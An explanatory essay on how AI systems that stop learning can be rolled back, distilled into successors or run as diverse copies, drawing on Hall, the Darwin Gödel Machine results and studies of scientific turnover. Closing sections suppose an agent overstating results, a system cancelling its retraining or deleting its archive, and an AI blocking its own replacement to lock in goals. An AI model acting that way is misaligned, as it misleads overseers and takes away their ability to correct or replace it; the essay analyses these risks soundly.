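An AI that has stopped learning doesn't have to repair itself if people or other AIs can replace it. They could bring back an earlier version, train a successor, or run many different copies and keep those that still learn. A person set in their ways has none of these options, but scientists as a group have kept learning even though many of them were set in their ways.

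### Hall's argument from science

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asked whether any machine could keep improving itself without limit. Many AI researchers called this idea the bootstrap fallacy, because every program built to do it had stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. The usual examples were AM and Eurisko, which came closest.

The sceptics' most general argument is that a system needs a strong inductive bias to learn quickly, but that this bias also makes it more likely to settle at a local maximum, a position better than anything nearby but worse than something further away. Any learner fast enough to be useful would therefore be limited. Animals seem to fit this pattern, since chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build an AI as capable as a chimpanzee.

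Hall replied that individual scientists have the same limits, while science as a whole doesn't seem to. Accepted theories restrict what scientists in a field can see until somebody breaks with them, as Alfred Wegener did when he proposed continental drift. Scientists have different biases, so together they can search for one that fits the world. If people can build one AI as capable as a scientist, they can build a community of them. Hall concluded that unlimited learning is possible, but that a single AI might get stuck, however fast and long-lived it was.

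The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, since a few centuries without an obvious ceiling don't prove that there is none. Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming turned out to be one of the things AI does best. That mistake weakens his forecast of slow progress more than his argument about communities.

Whether the argument applies to AIs depends on how different they are. Suppose only 1% of possible biases would lead a researcher to recognise the new kidney disease. Among 300 researchers with independent biases, there is a 95% chance that at least one has a suitable bias. Among 300 identical copies of one AI, the chance is 1%. If the 300 AIs run on five different models, and every copy of a model has the same bias, the chance is about 5%. The community also needs a way to find out that the dissenter is right,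 which in science usually means an experiment.

### Going back to an earlier version

Developers can restore an old version of an AI exactly if they kept the file. The restored AI has whatever ability to learn it had then, along with any faults, but loses everything it has learned since.

Suppose the hospital saves its AI every week and keeps the last twelve versions. If a fault appears and nobody notices for twenty weeks, every saved version will contain it. If the hospital instead keeps versions that are roughly 1, 2, 4 and 8 weeks old, doubling up to 512, it needs only about ten versions to reach back almost ten years.

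Restoring an old version doesn't remove whatever caused the fault. The language models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied began to lose plasticity after a certain amount of training. Rolling one back would make it easier to train again, but it would lose plasticity again as it relearned what the rollback had erased. Developers therefore have to change something the second time, such as the data or the weight decay.

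The AI's effects on the outside world also remain after an earlier version is restored. If doctors have copied the AI's mistaken advice into their notes, the restored version may learn the mistake from those notes.

### Training a fresh successor

A new network with random weights doesn't inherit the old network's loss of plasticity. It can still acquire much of the old network's knowledge through distillation, by training on cases that the old network has labelled.

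Some of the old AI's mistakes will disappear during distillation. If it mislabels one kidney patient in ten at random, the new AI will see many similar patients, nine-tenths of them correctly labelled, and can learn the right rule. But if the old AI wrongly labels every patient with a certain combination of symptoms "flu", the new one will learn that too. Distillation can therefore fix a failure to update while passing on a false belief. It can also pass on a missing distinction, because if the old AI ignores the order of symptoms, its labels won't reflect that order.

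Training the successor on the original patient records avoids this problem, but it takes more work and is possible only if the records were kept. A compromise is to use the old AI's labels only where later evidence, such as a laboratory result, supports them.

### Copies that try different things

The main benefit of having several copies is that they can explore without depending on one agent's early luck. The short-sighted bandit agent described earlier had a one-in-nine chance of abandoning the better arm forever. If ten such agents learn separately and then compare results, the chance that all ten have abandoned it is about 1 in 3.5 billion. Sharing every result immediately removes this benefit. If the ten agents take turns, and each reads a record of all earlier results before choosing, they behave exactly like one agent, and the chance that they abandon the better arm forever is again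 one in nine.

Developers can also let a copy try an edit that would be too risky for the only working system. They can run the copy in an isolated simulation and delete the copy if the edit goes wrong, but they will learn nothing about dangers that the simulation leaves out.

Someone then has to choose between the copies, and test scores can be misleading. Suppose 100 copies are equally good and each diagnoses 80% of patients correctly. If the hospital tests each copy on a separate group of 100 patients, the best will score about 90% by luck. A second test on new patients would show that the high score was luck. Selection also preserves any fault the test doesn't measure, which is a more lasting problem. An ordinary diagnostic test doesn't measure how quickly a copy can learn to diagnose a new disease, so the copy with the highest score could be the least adaptable. To measure adaptability,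 the hospital would have to train each copy on something unfamiliar and compare their progress, as in the Vietnamese test.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine without its archive

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* is a practical test of whether old and varied versions help. In each round, the system picks a coding agent from its archive. The agent reads the logs of its own attempts at the test problems, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code. The chance that the system picks a given agent is proportional to

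1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working offspring)

An agent that scores 50% and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 30% and has no offspring gets 0.12. The system is therefore slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent. Every agent with less than a perfect score keeps some chance of being chosen.

The researchers compared the full system with three reduced versions on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a test that uses several programming languages:

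| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive still had a simple rollback. If an edit left the agent unable to edit code, the system went back to the latest agent that could. This prevented total failure but not edits that made the agent somewhat worse, and the agent gained almost nothing in 80 rounds. Resetting only after a collapse is therefore a poor defence against gradual decline.

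The paper reports repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The difference between 39.7% and 39.0% on SWE-bench could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 50% and 23% is hard to explain by chance.

Some of the improvements also carried over to a different language model. The system found its best SWE-bench agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that agent solved 59.5% of problems, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent, found using o3-mini, beat the starting agent by only about one point with either Claude model. So improvements found using one model may help its successor a lot or hardly at all.

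Newer systems can change more of themselves than the Darwin Gödel Machine could. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and that this approach has improved performance on several kinds of task.

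That freedom could put the archive at risk. Deleting old agents would save storage without lowering the current agent's score, so a system that judged edits by their immediate results might count the deletion as an improvement. In the experiment, the disadvantage of having no archive became clear only over many rounds.

### When a star scientist dies

Scientists are eventually replaced, whether or not they want to be. The physicist Max Planck thought this turnover was essential, because opponents of a new truth eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in the life sciences.

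"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" studied 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It compared 3,076 small fields in which they had worked with 31,142 similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a scientist's death, publications by their collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields, and publications by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the rise fully offset the fall.

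The new papers were unusually influential. The number among the most-cited 1% of all papers rose by about 38%, while the number outside the most-cited quarter showed no clear change. Most of the growth came from researchers who had published little or nothing in the field before. They worked on its main topics but drew on newer research and on ideas from other fields.

The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders out deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge applications for US government health research grants, and only three edited journals. The effect was largest in fields that had lost the most accomplished stars, so outsiders may have been reluctant to compete with them.

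The study is evidence that a dominant expert can discourage alternatives even while still doing good work. It doesn't show that the stars had stopped learning, and Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier research found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. They also warn against applying the numbers to other sciences, and applying them to AI would be a bigger stretch.

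Something similar could still happen if every hospital used the same excellent diagnostic AI. Other developers might see no point in building a different one, so nobody would discover what a different AI could have noticed. Unlike a scientific field, the hospitals could find out without losing their AI's knowledge, by withdrawing it for a while and keeping a copy.

### How AI improves now

The largest improvements in AI systems so far have come from laboratories training one model after another, with each model helping to build the next. Willison (2026), who writes about software, calls this process "recursive self-improvement". It includes natural restarts, because a new model trained from random weights doesn't inherit the old weights. But it can still inherit the old models' mistakes through the text and code they helped to write.

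Clark (2026) writes in *Automating AI Research* that AI can now automate a major component of AI research, including writing and checking code. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Clark puts this at about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours by spring 2026. METR also reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

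A series of models that improves this quickly hasn't stalled. But the tasks are mostly software problems whose answers a program can check, and people still decide what to train and when to release it. The trend therefore provides little evidence about an AI that sets its own direction.

Open-ended research is harder to judge. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, notes that AI research benchmarks cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results, and that agents are now making progress on those tasks.

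An agent might overstate what it has achieved when results are hard to verify. If a system relied on its own reports to decide which changes to keep, it could then keep changes that hadn't worked and build on them.

AI as Normal Technology describes two direct tests of open-ended research. Agents had six days and a large computing budget to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both attempts. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show the value of a judge who knows the subject and didn't take part in the work.

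Such outside judgment may become rarer as AI takes over more of the process. The research group Epoch AI has divided a frontier company's research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Companies also set their own thresholds. According to FutureSearch, Google DeepMind reports in its published description of Gemini 4 Argon that the model has not reached the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research.

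Such assessments need checking too. METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic relied on a survey about model use, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and question framing.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, a newsletter essay, argues that AI will keep helping to improve AI, but that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than to an explosion. Agents are good at improving a single number, while the best researchers balance many goals at once. People will also continue to control the budgets. And adding more agents brings diminishing returns, which the essay illustrates with Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work can be shared among *n* agents, the project goes faster by a factor of

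1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *n*)

When agents can share 90% of the work on a project, ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast. Even ten thousand can't finish it more than ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% has to be done in sequence.

The Interconnects essay's remarks about similarity matter more to Hall's reply than its case for slower progress does. Agents built on similar models draw on the same range of solutions, so ten thousand of them may have the range of ideas of a much smaller scientific community. Interconnects also doubts that this kind of work will produce new paradigms. That doubt now looks too strong for fields where results can be checked reliably, because AI's mathematical results of autumn 2026, which came after the essay, included methods that surprised experts.

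### Why a faulty system might stay in place

Restarts, copies and successors help only if somebody uses them. An AI that decides for itself when to reset will rely on the same beliefs and tests that may be at fault. The hospital AI might spend years treating its missed kidney cases as bad luck. If it has a 1% chance each month of recognising the problem, the fault will last 100 months on average.

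Retraining on a fixed schedule avoids this difficulty. If the hospital trains a fresh model from the original records every year, a fault that builds up in one model can last at most a year, even if nobody notices it. In most years the retraining will be unnecessary, and an AI trying to save money might cancel it. Retraining also won't fix a fault that comes from the records or the design, because each new model would develop it again.

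Comparing several AIs has a similar weakness, because a fault they all share won't show up as a disagreement. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and developers often copy each other's methods. According to Interconnects, two or perhaps three laboratories are pulling ahead of the rest. That would leave fewer independent models to compare, making experiments and people who learned their subject without AI more important as outside checks.

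A powerful system could also deliberately block its own replacement. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of goals for millions of years or longer. Human rulers die, and their successors want different things, but an AI can make exact copies of itself and use them to correct errors. Suppose it stores eleven copies, each with an independent 1% chance per year of getting a particular bit wrong. The chance that most of the copies get that bit wrong in a given year is about 1 in 2 billion, so the system can almost always recover the correct value by majority vote and repair the faulty copies.

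The tools used to undo damage could also erase what an AI has learned. If one copy discovered a good reason to change the shared goal, the others might notice only that it no longer matched and restore it from the original file. Rollback could therefore prevent lock-in or maintain it, depending on who decides which version is correct.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that such lasting control is feasible, but not that it is likely. It would require a system or an alliance strong enough to hold off every rival. Their argument is about goals, and an AI with a fixed goal could keep learning chemistry indefinitely. The lock-in would extend to its beliefs if it began avoiding information that might change its goal, or refused to build successors that might reason differently.

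Dominance could have some of the same effects without any such plan. Suppose one AI allocated most of the world's computing power and funded only the proposals that scored well on its own tests. An unfamiliar design that needed years of development would rarely be funded long enough to show good results. If several independent organisations owned large amounts of computing power, one of them could still train the successor that the dominant AI had rejected.
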